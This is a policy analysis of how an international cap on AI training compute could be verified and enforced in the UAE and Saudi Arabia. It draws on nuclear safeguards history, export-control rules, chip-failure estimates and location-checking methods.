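Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. They expect developers who wanted to break an agreement to prefer this method, because a very large data center attracts attention. Monitoring may therefore have to cover even fairly small sites.

Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, according to The National, so splitting a run across sites would make it less efficient. If spreading 100,000 GB300 chips over 20 sites halved their useful speed, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 58 days instead of 29. The delay would be inconvenient but would be unlikely to prevent the run.

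Splitting training across sites matters mainly under a high cap. A single site with 5,000 chips could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, so a violator would not need to split the training. The same site would need almost 20 months to reach a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so linking it to other sites would save substantial time.

An agreement could borrow the American rule's definition of *linked data centers*, which Holland & Knight say covers separate sites whose network connections let them operate as a single pooled resource. Inspectors could look for large, regular exchanges of data between sites. But if the UAE spread its campus over many locations, the operators would have ordinary reasons to connect them, such as backing up data and balancing the load from users. A fast link would then justify checking the workloads at both ends, but it wouldn't be evidence of a violation. Checking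 would be much harder if one of the linked sites were in a country outside the agreement.

Distributed training is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. They add that tracking becomes easier when export controls keep the chips in fewer countries, since fewer governments have to cooperate. The Gulf build-out adds at least two governments that would have to cooperate.

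### Moving before the rules take effect

Negotiating an agreement would probably take months or years, and companies could use that time to move chips to a place where they expected the rules to be looser. They could also rush to finish large models, which they could keep using under most versions of a pause.

The November 2026 rule shows one way to limit the rush. It took effect three days after the Commerce Department released it on November 16. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, according to WilmerHale. The rule gave data centers with large Chinese customers 90 days, but that delay would be much too long for a training cap, since Stargate UAE's first phase could complete three runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The cap should apply immediately, while states could have longer to complete their inventories.

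US export licensing would do little to slow a move to the UAE, because eight large American companies no longer need individual licenses to send chips there. Buildings and power are a tighter constraint. Khazna enclosed the first two 100 MW buildings at Stargate UAE within about 12 months of the project's announcement, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Because construction takes this long, satellites would show a large expansion well before it was ready, though they would not show chips stored in a warehouse. Khazna had hundreds of pieces of equipment in weatherproof storage on the site before the war with Iran disrupted deliveries, and a company could stockpile chips in the same way.

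To remove the incentive to move chips during the talks, negotiators could choose a baseline date before the talks began and require states to report every large transfer since then. If the same cap applied in the Gulf as in the United States, a company would also gain nothing by moving there unless it expected weaker inspections.

### Carbon leakage and flags of convenience

Climate policy has a similar problem. *Carbon leakage* happens when limits on emissions in one country cause emissions to rise elsewhere, for example because steelmakers move abroad or lose sales to foreign competitors. Economists measure it as the increase outside the regulated area divided by the reduction inside it. When Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared a dozen economic models in 2012, the leakage rates ranged from 5 to 19 percent and averaged 12 percent.

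Empirical studies have found mixed effects. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr's *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent. But Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European Union's emissions trading system had caused leakage in manufacturing. The price of emissions was low for many years, and the EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave.

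AI training could leak abroad more easily than industrial emissions, because a developer can send a training job to rented chips in another country within a day, while a steelworks takes years to move. A single leaked run could also defeat a training cap meant to prevent one dangerous model, whereas a cut in emissions still delivers 90 percent of its climate benefit if 10 percent of it leaks.

The European Union now charges importers of some goods for the carbon emitted in making them. A ban on using models trained above the cap would follow the same logic, but it would be harder to enforce. Unlike a shipment of steel, a model can be copied over the internet without a customs officer seeing it, and its answers don't show how many FLOP went into training it.

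A *flag of convenience* is the registration of a ship in a country other than its owner's, often to get lower taxes or looser labor rules. More than 70 percent of the world's shipping capacity is registered under a foreign flag, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries. A Gulf state with weak AI rules could attract AI training in a similar way.

Governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Major safety and pollution conventions require governments to treat ships from non-member states no more favorably than those of members, so a shipowner gains little from registering in a country that hasn't joined. The inspections seem to have an effect. In a 2008 study of Swedish port inspections, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found that ships had roughly 60 percent fewer deficiencies at their next inspection.

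Ships have to return to port, which gives other states repeated chances to enforce the rules. A data center in Abu Dhabi never has to leave the country, so the closest equivalent is its owner's regular need for new chips, spare parts and software from abroad.

### How long could a host keep running the chips?

Gulf data centers depend on foreign supplies, which is the main argument against treating them as a serious loophole. A host that seized a data center or expelled the inspectors would lose access to new American chips, and probably to Nvidia's support and many of the engineers. This would be a serious loss for states that have committed so much to AI, although the chips already in the building would still work.

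The host country's first obstacle would be taking control of the data center. At a US-operated site, the American company would hold the passwords and manage the software that assigns jobs to chips. It could lock the system or erase the data before its staff left. The host might then need weeks or months to rebuild the software, depending on how many experienced engineers stayed. Saudi Arabia could move faster at Oxagon, where a Saudi company is to run the data center.

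After that, the chips would fail gradually. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days. If each failure had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of the chips a year. A restart or repair fixes many such faults, so the true rate of loss was probably lower. The rate could be higher at a site without trained staff or spare parts.

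The next table assumes that the first phase starts with 100,000 working GB300 chips and that none are replaced. The last column shows how many runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP the chips could complete if they did nothing else.

| Chips lost each year | Still working after 1 year | After 4 years | Time until half have failed | Runs completed in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 14 years | 46 |
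| 9% | 91% | 69% | 7 years | 42 |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 3 years | 33 |

These figures are optimistic for the host because they leave out failures in power supplies, cooling and network equipment, any of which can stop many chips at once. The operator could take parts from broken racks to keep others running, as Russian airlines have done with their Western aircraft since sanctions cut off official supplies in 2022. The site could probably do large training runs for three to five years, with its capacity declining throughout.

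Experience in China suggests that chips remain useful without the manufacturer's help. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo argued that smuggling is difficult and risky because data centers are complex, and said that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products, according to Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Buyers in China have still bought them, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies there were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. For comparison, if 9 percent of its chips failed each year, Stargate UAE's first phase would initially have about 750 failures a month. More recently, Nvidia's B300 chips turned up in a data center used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

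The chips would become outdated before most of them failed. IFP, an American think tank, notes that developers have kept using older generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, the share held by a site that received no new chips would halve every nine months, falling to about a fortieth of its original level after four years. A cutoff would therefore badly hurt a Gulf state that wanted to compete with American companies.

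This would be much less of a deterrent during a pause. If everyone else had stopped training frontier models, the host could move ahead with old chips. If it could obtain better training methods, the same chips would also become more useful over time. The first phase of Stargate UAE could match the largest published training run in its first month, before a shortage of spare parts was noticeable. To prevent that run, the members would need safeguards that were already working when the host broke the agreement, such as slow links between groups of chips.

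## What do the nuclear safeguards records of the UAE and Saudi Arabia suggest?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both had to decide how much inspection to accept in return for nuclear technology they could not build themselves. In the late 2000s the UAE agreed to almost everything Washington asked for and chose a builder for its reactors within two years. Saudi Arabia bargained for more than a decade and signed a looser agreement in July 2026, which had not taken effect by December 3. These records show how each state has dealt with inspectors, but uranium is much easier to inspect than computing.

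### What each agreement lets inspectors do

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state reports its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors check the reports by counting, weighing and sampling the material, using seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They normally go only to places where the state has declared nuclear material. The agency can ask for a *special inspection* elsewhere if the state's information seems inadequate, but it has rarely done so, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

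A *small quantities protocol* suspends most of these duties for a state with very little nuclear material. Under the original version, which both Gulf states had, a state did not have to send a full initial report, and the IAEA made no routine inspections. A state could hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, which the IAEA considers roughly enough, once enriched, for one nuclear weapon. The agency's board tightened the standard text in 2005, partly because inspectors could not check that a state was below the limits. The small-site exemption in Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement has a similar weakness, because inspectors would not visit the groups of chips it exempts.

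The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, after it had missed secret weapons work in Iraq. The protocol widened inspectors' access, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favors strict nuclear controls. Inspectors can visit places that support a nuclear program but hold no nuclear material, such as uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They can also ask to see any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and can go to undeclared places to resolve inconsistencies.

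A country needs a *123 agreement*, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel. The agreement gives the US government rights, such as a veto over enriching American-supplied uranium, and leaves most inspections to the IAEA.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | In force since 2003 | In force since 2009 |
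| Small quantities protocol | From 2003, until the nuclear program outgrew it | From 2009 to 2024 |
| Additional Protocol | In force since December 2010 | None |
| 123 agreement | In force since December 2009 | Signed in July 2026, not yet in force |
| Extra safeguards agreement with the United States | None | Signed in July 2026, not yet in force |
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after a joint study |

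### The UAE's bargain of 2009

In 2008 the UAE promised in a policy paper to buy nuclear fuel abroad instead of making it. This ruled out *enrichment*, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and *reprocessing*, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either process can produce material for reactors or for weapons.

The 123 agreement turned the policy into a legal obligation to the United States. In a message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), President Obama called it the first such obligation in an agreement of this type. If the UAE materially violated it, the United States could stop cooperating, demand the return of what it had supplied and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. In exceptional circumstances, it could also have plutonium or enriched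 uranium removed from the UAE. In return, it promised to try to keep the UAE reliably supplied with fuel.

The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before Washington would license nuclear exports. The Congressional Research Service's 2010 report *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* records that the UAE did so on December 20, 2010, a year and three days after the 123 agreement took effect. The UAE's Federal Law 6 of 2009 also prohibits enrichment and reprocessing, so the country would have to change both the law and the agreement before it could enrich uranium.

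South Korea supplied the reactors, but their design drew on American technology, so the UAE still needed US cooperation. The United States has similar leverage over chips that Taiwanese factories make to American designs. All four reactors have been running since 2024, four years later than planned.

The IAEA publishes its safeguards conclusions once a year. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it can conclude at most that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the agency can reach the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the state stayed in peaceful use, usually after several years of evaluation. Only the UAE is eligible for this conclusion, because Saudi Arabia does not have an Additional Protocol. The agency has not reported a diversion of declared material in either country.

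The UAE was much slower to control what passed through its ports. The Congressional Research Service reports that the UAE adopted a stronger export control law in 2007, but by mid-2010 it had not issued the implementing regulations or fully staffed a national body to enforce them. Some members of Congress wanted the UAE to stem illicit trade with Iran before the nuclear agreement took effect. For AI, this suggests that a state could admit inspectors to a few large sites and still struggle to stop smugglers from re-exporting chips.

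### Saudi Arabia's longer negotiation

Saudi Arabia obtained its small quantities protocol in 2005, shortly before the IAEA tightened the standard text, and the protocol took effect with the safeguards agreement in 2009. Its exemption from full inspections became harder to justify as an Argentine company built a research reactor in the kingdom, and the IAEA repeatedly asked Riyadh to update the protocol. Saudi Arabia announced in 2023 that it would give up the exemption, and did so in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Some accounts mistakenly date the whole safeguards agreement to 2024. The reactor is complete but has no fuel, so Saudi Arabia accepted full inspections while there was still little to inspect.

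Saudi Arabia has refused the Additional Protocol and wants to make its own nuclear fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* quotes the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, as saying in 2019, "We want to go for the full cycle". Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said since 2018 that the kingdom would acquire a nuclear weapon if Iran did. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its commitments. The kingdom denied reports that it had worked with China on a plant to process uranium ore, and declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. An Additional Protocol would give inspectors a regular way to check such reports.

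American negotiators spent years asking Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and renounce enrichment, then dropped both demands. The July 2026 agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment in Saudi Arabia. If the two governments then agree in writing, enrichment could begin at up to 5 percent, the level for ordinary reactor fuel, and go up to 20 percent after another study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the first study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

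Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia instead, as The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* notes. That threat may have helped its case. But FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), an American think tank's critique of the agreement, finds no public evidence that either country had offered Saudi Arabia enrichment technology.

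The administration sent the agreement to Congress on August 24. In October, Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block it (Krakoff, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). As of December 3, the Senate expected to vote that day or the following week, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. The agreement can take effect after December 14 unless both chambers vote against it, and President Trump could veto a resolution blocking it.

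Trump has also said that approval depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The nuclear agreement contains no such condition, and the Saudi government insists on a clear path to a Palestinian state before it joins. Even if the agreement takes effect, the Democrats who won both chambers in November could make it hard to carry out, as AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) points out.

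### The substitute for the Additional Protocol

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors would carry out the agreement, and the agency's board would have to approve it before any joint nuclear work began, although some reports describe it as leaving out the IAEA.

The agreement applies only to *covered sites*, where Saudi Arabia does nuclear work under its agreement with the United States. Saudi Arabia would have to list these sites, describe each building and its contents, report relevant imports from the United States, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. Inspectors could visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on the site, and take environmental samples. The Additional Protocol has the same notice periods, so the main difference is where inspectors may go.

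| What inspectors want to see | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A building on a joint US-Saudi site | Yes | Yes |
| A uranium mine that Saudi Arabia runs alone | Yes | Apparently not |
| A centrifuge factory without American involvement | Yes | Apparently not |
| A suspected undeclared site | Yes, to resolve a question or inconsistency | No clear right, only consultations |

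The critics think the last row matters most, because a covert program would probably avoid American-supplied sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. He and the critics may be judging different things, since the terms could work well at covered sites and still leave the IAEA unable to conclude much about the rest of the country. Grossi also cannot make Saudi Arabia accept the Additional Protocol, so he may prefer some extra access to none.

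An AI agreement on the Saudi model might let inspectors into data centers with American chips. In Saudi Arabia, inspections could cover the planned Nvidia systems at Oxagon but would miss Huawei's cloud data centers in Riyadh and any undeclared site with smuggled chips. China would probably be concerned about the uninspected chips unless they were its own.

### The UAE's equal-terms clause

In 2009, the UAE protected itself in case a neighbor got a better deal. In their 123 agreement, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave any other state in the Middle East without nuclear weapons. Negotiators took the idea from a 1981 American agreement with Egypt.

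If another state in the region gets better terms, the clause lets the UAE ask Washington for details and then for talks about amending its own agreement to restore equal terms. It does not give the UAE the better terms automatically. Two side letters to the Saudi agreement are classified, so the UAE might not learn all the terms it wants to compare. The clause applies only to the UAE's agreement with the United States. The Additional Protocol is a separate commitment to the IAEA, and a new deal with Washington would not cancel it.

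The possibility of enrichment in Saudi Arabia gives the UAE its strongest reason yet to use the clause. But the Saudi terms are not in force and provide for a study rather than an enrichment plant, so the United States could argue that the UAE had nothing to match yet. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, has asked how the United States would respond if the UAE sought to renegotiate. According to FDD, the official American assessment of the Saudi agreement does not examine whether the UAE would want enrichment too.

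An earlier episode suggests that the UAE might complain without acting. In 2015, the United States and other powers accepted limited enrichment in Iran. The clause did not apply, because the accord with Iran was not an American agreement to supply nuclear technology. But Ed Royce, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Ambassador Otaiba had told him that the UAE no longer felt bound by its renunciation. The Emirati embassy said the country's commitments had not changed. Dawn reported that a senior American nuclear official told Congress he knew of no request to drop the restriction. Eleven years later, the UAE has no enrichment program.

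### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

On an optimistic reading, the records suggest that Gulf states accept inspectors when they need foreign technology. The UAE brought the Additional Protocol into force because it could not get American nuclear exports otherwise. Even Saudi Arabia ended its exemption and agreed to short-notice inspections at covered sites. The UAE wanted reactors sooner and accepted stricter terms than Saudi Arabia did. Both states now want AI chips quickly, which may make them willing to accept inspections of data centers.

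The Saudi concessions are weaker evidence than they look. A small quantities protocol suspends inspections only until a state puts nuclear material into a reactor, so Saudi Arabia would have lost the exemption anyway when it fueled its own. It has also not yet admitted anyone under the bilateral agreement. The UAE's record is more persuasive because the country has been subject to the Additional Protocol for 16 years.

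Factors other than urgency could also explain the difference. The UAE had no declared ambition to make nuclear fuel, while Saudi Arabia hopes to mine and enrich its own uranium. Saudi leaders openly tied their nuclear choices to Iran's. The UAE may have needed to reassure a Congress worried about Emirati trade with Iran. The two states also finished their negotiations under very different American presidents. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

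Other Middle Eastern states complicate the pattern further. Kuwait and Bahrain brought Additional Protocols into force without building any power reactors, so a state may accept one for reasons other than securing nuclear supplies. Egypt is building Russian reactors without an Additional Protocol, so needing a foreign supplier isn't enough to make a state accept one if the supplier doesn't insist on it.

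The UAE also gave up less in 2009 than it might have to give up now under a training limit. It renounced fuel-making plants that it did not have and said it did not want, and kept the reactors. The closest AI equivalent would be to renounce large training runs and use its data centers only for models trained elsewhere. That would suit a campus built to serve customers in the region, but the UAE has already trained one model above the draft agreement's cap, Falcon 180B, and may want to train others.

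Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job than AI inspectors would. The four Emirati reactors hold 964 fuel assemblies, 241 in each core, while Stargate UAE's first phase has about 100,000 chips. Operators have to shut a reactor down to refuel it, which they do about every 18 months. Between refuelings, seals and cameras can show that nobody has opened the core. An AI operator, by contrast, can switch a chip from inference to training in minutes.

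The American right to take supplies back would also be less useful for chips than for reactor fuel. Used fuel still contains the plutonium that a government might worry about, so removing it removes the danger. If chips were removed, the host or the developer could still have a copy of any model trained on them.

In 2009, the UAE was dealing with an agency more than 50 years old, and many states had already accepted the same standard protocol. As of September 2026, 144 states had accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association. The UAE could see what inspectors did in other countries and could not easily claim that the rules singled it out. An AI agreement would instead have to ask Gulf states to admit a new inspectorate whose methods nobody has tried at this scale.

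Data center inspections could also expose more secrets than inspections of Emirati power reactors. The reactors are civilian, use a well-known design and run on imported fuel, so inspectors can learn most of what they need without seeing commercially valuable secrets. At a data center, inspectors might see tenants' models and data. Nuclear inspectors do protect commercial secrets at enrichment plants, but the UAE has no such plants, so its good record is weak evidence of how it would treat inspectors near its most sensitive information.

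Saudi Arabia may later provide a closer comparison. According to press reports, the United States might build and run a "black box" enrichment plant in the kingdom, with Saudi staff kept away from the centrifuges. The host would own the land and want the product, while a foreign operator would control the technology, much as at Stargate UAE. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak from such a plant, that Saudi Arabia could seize it if relations broke down, and that a war could endanger it. If the two governments agreed on rules for inspecting the plant, AI negotiators would learn more from those rules than from the Emirati reactors.

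### Would softer Saudi terms weaken Emirati duties on AI?

The nuclear equal-terms clause covers only nuclear cooperation, so it gives the UAE no legal right to lighter AI rules. Any effect on those rules would come through bargaining. Emirati officials could conclude that the UAE promised too much in 2009 and that Saudi Arabia did better by waiting. They could also offer to leave the nuclear agreement unchanged in return for easier terms on chips.

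A country that delayed accepting inspections would lose much more with AI chips than with reactors. Saudi Arabia signed its nuclear agreement 17 years after the UAE and could still buy a modern reactor, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. The UAE therefore has a strong reason to accept inspections early if its chip supply really depends on doing so.

So far, chip supply hasn't depended on nuclear safeguards commitments. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for the UAE's G42 as for Saudi Arabia's Humain, although only the UAE had an Additional Protocol. The UAE received easier export rules in July 2026, partly as a reward for its help against Iran. Emirati negotiators would have little reason to think that strict nuclear commitments had helped their country get more computing power.

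The UAE's existing AI commitments are also mostly to the United States. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes joint commitments to protect technology and says the Abu Dhabi campus will meet American security standards. These commitments resemble the duties in the 123 agreement more than those in the Additional Protocol, because they reassure the supplier without giving international inspectors access.

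A softer Saudi nuclear agreement is unlikely to change the UAE's AI terms much by itself. A softer Saudi AI agreement would matter more, because the two states compete for the same customers. If OpenAI's tenants could avoid inspections by moving from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh, the UAE would lose business by being strict. The UAE would probably ask for another equal-terms clause like the one in its 2009 nuclear agreement, which would let it seek to renegotiate its AI agreement if Saudi Arabia got weaker terms. The United States could instead promise the UAE not to supply chips to any Gulf state that did not accept the same inspections. A softer Saudi deal would then break that promise rather than give the UAE a reason to loosen its own terms.

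## Can chip suppliers make compliance a condition of sale?

An American promise to sell chips to Gulf states only if they accept inspections would work as long as they could not buy comparable chips elsewhere, and for now they can't. Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML buys the mirrors for them from one German company, Zeiss. According to a column in Mint, one of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to buy one secretly.

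American law reaches most of this supply chain through the *foreign direct product rule*, which applies US export controls to foreign-made goods if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can therefore need US government permission without ever entering the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this provision still applies worldwide to advanced chips under the November 2026 rule on remote access. Holland & Knight add that factories now need a license to hand over certain advanced chips if the US government has not approved or authorized the designer.

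### What Washington has required of Gulf buyers

The first conditions applied to a single company, G42. In 2023 and 2024, it said it was replacing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* describes the deal as tied to security guarantees. The two companies said they had also signed a binding assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft said it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises, so enforcement depended partly on Microsoft, which also wanted the deal to succeed.

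In May 2025 the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those on its own territory. Although this condition does not cover what the chips compute, it could give Washington leverage that lasts after the chips have been delivered. If the UAE owned several gigawatts of data centers in Texas, Washington could restrict them in response to a violation in Abu Dhabi.

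American companies were to operate about four fifths of the chips under the plan discussed that month. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain themselves. It said both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them.

The rule of July 2026 replaced most individual licenses for the UAE with a list of approved recipients. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), exporters must confirm that the recipient and every end user are on the list, and must still keep records and check for sanctions and prohibited uses. Other Emirati companies can apply to join, and Mondaq reports that Commerce judges applicants on their ability to comply and their track record. G42 must go through the same process when its temporary approval ends in about April 2027, and Washington could then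 ask for inspection rights. Washington would lose that opportunity if G42 had become a "U.S. company" by then, because G42 would not have to apply.

Washington has already given up some of its leverage. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* says Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the July change for years, while earlier administrations feared that the technology could leak to China. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's support in the war with Iran and its trade with the United States. It also cited Emirati commitments to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), but the deal did not include international inspection.

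An outsider can read only some of these conditions in full:

| Condition | What is public |
|---|---|
| Approved recipients in the UAE | The names and the procedure for joining |
| Checks on customers with Chinese owners | The full rule |
| Matching investment in the United States | A general promise |
| Security and reporting duties of G42 and Humain | That they exist |
| Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 | An outline |

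China could not rely on conditions it has never seen. If these conditions became treaty duties, the parties would have to publish them or at least show them to one another.

### How many chips have been licensed and delivered?

Companies and the Commerce Department have published a few figures, in different units. Microsoft counts in units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip about a third as fast as the H100.

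| Recipient | Stage | Published figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, under the Biden administration's licenses | Delivered | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 7,000 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | Licensed | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| Nvidia's American customers in the UAE, October 2025 | Licensed | None | Unknown |
| G42, November 2025 | Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
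| Humain, November 2025 | Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| Humain's first supercomputer | Announced | 18,000 GB300s | 45,000 |

AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* cites press reports for the October 2025 licenses. Al Majalla gives the figure for Humain's supercomputer and says the company plans for several hundred thousand chips over five years.

The published figures for the UAE add up to about 114,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Stargate UAE's first phase should hold, so most of that site's chips must be arriving under licenses of undisclosed size or under the July exemption. Microsoft's 21,500 is the only published number of delivered chips.

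The July exemption will widen the gap, because a license application states a quantity in advance and shipments to approved recipients no longer need a license. The November rule includes a useful alternative for Southeast Asia and Brazil, where American-owned recipients don't need a license but, Katten notes, their purchases must appear in monthly reports. A monthly report on chips going to the UAE would take exporters little extra work, since they already keep the records.

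### Site visits and location checks

Under the Data Center Validated End-User program, which the United States published in 2024, a company could receive chips for large foreign data centers without individual licenses if it accepted on-site reviews by American officials and reported on its use of the chips. Its host government also had to give security assurances. The November 2026 rule abolished the program, according to Holland & Knight.

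The Commerce Department also considered new conditions that grew stricter with the size of the order. According to press reports in March 2026, a draft would have given small orders a simple review and might have required buyers of larger clusters to accept American site visits. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, the host government would have had to make security promises and matching investments. Stargate UAE's first phase would have fallen below that threshold, but the full one-gigawatt project would have far exceeded it. The department withdrew the draft the same month.

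Ordinary *end-use checks* continue. The US Commerce Department has long posted an export control officer in Dubai, who visits companies to check that American goods are where they should be. Nvidia also inspects some sites after shipment, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*. These visits are meant to find smuggled hardware, not to establish what the chips have computed.

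Location software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can do part of this work between visits. An early version of Nvidia's location software reportedly estimated a chip's position from how long it took to answer a server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

- Greatest possible distance in kilometers = 100 × response time in milliseconds

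If a server in Abu Dhabi gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. It can't be in China, whose nearest border is about 2,400 kilometers away, but it could be in Riyadh or southern Iran. Even an answer within one millisecond could come from either Stargate UAE or a warehouse in a suburb of Abu Dhabi. An operator can delay an answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip can't appear closer than it is unless someone has copied its secret key to another device.

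This is accurate enough for enforcing American export controls, which mainly requires confirming that a chip is not in China. A treaty inventory would have to identify the building each chip is in, which would require a server inside that building as well as cameras and seals. It would also need a rule for chips that stop responding, because hundreds might fail each month at Stargate UAE's first phase, and inspectors would want to see each one.

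The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company policy into a legal requirement, but Congress had not passed it as of early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included it in the annual defense bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it. The prospects are good, because Congress has passed a defense bill every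 year for more than half a century.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Depending on how Commerce defined inventory monitoring, a company might comply through record-keeping and occasional counts, without collecting location data from the chips themselves. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and Commerce would study further safeguards. The bill would send the reports to the US government but not to an international body.

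### From sales conditions to treaty duties

Several existing conditions come close to what an agreement would need, but each would have to serve more governments than one.

| American practice | Treaty duty | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters check that each recipient is approved | Declare every delivery | A secretariat receives the records too |
| Some cloud companies report chip locations | Report the location of every chip | The duty covers American operators |
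| Commerce and Nvidia visit after shipment | Admit inspectors | The host consents in advance to a multinational team |
| Commerce can remove a buyer from its list | Suspend supply after a violation | All suppliers act on a shared finding |

Declaration would be the easiest duty to add, because sellers need to know who receives their chips anyway. Suspension would be the hardest, because Washington can cut off a buyer for reasons unrelated to AI, and a host state would want protection against that. A treaty could require the secretariat to make a finding of noncompliance before suppliers stopped deliveries, but that would give the host more time to use the chips it already had.

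An American policy from 2022 offers a model for responding to refused inspections. If a foreign government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, Commerce places the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, Commerce begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which blocks most sales. China's commerce ministry soon allowed more checks, and in December 2022 Washington removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List. This is good evidence that an automatic deadline can win access even from a rival government.

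The same 120 days would be far too long for a training cap, so the treaty would need a shorter deadline for workload checks, perhaps measured in hours. It could keep the 120 days for disputes about the inventory.

Suppliers could also release chips in batches. If the first phase received 25,000 chips at a time, inspectors could account for one batch before the next left Taiwan. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* similarly proposes that the number of suspected diversions to American adversaries should influence how many chips the UAE could buy next. Suspicion is a poor basis for an international rule, because the accuser could reduce a rival's supply without proving anything. A rule based on the share of chips that inspectors fail to find would be harder to manipulate.

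Supplying chips in batches works best while most of them are still undelivered. The first phase is only a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt, so suppliers could still withhold the other 400,000 GB300s or their successors. Once the whole cluster was running, they could withhold only replacements and upgrades.

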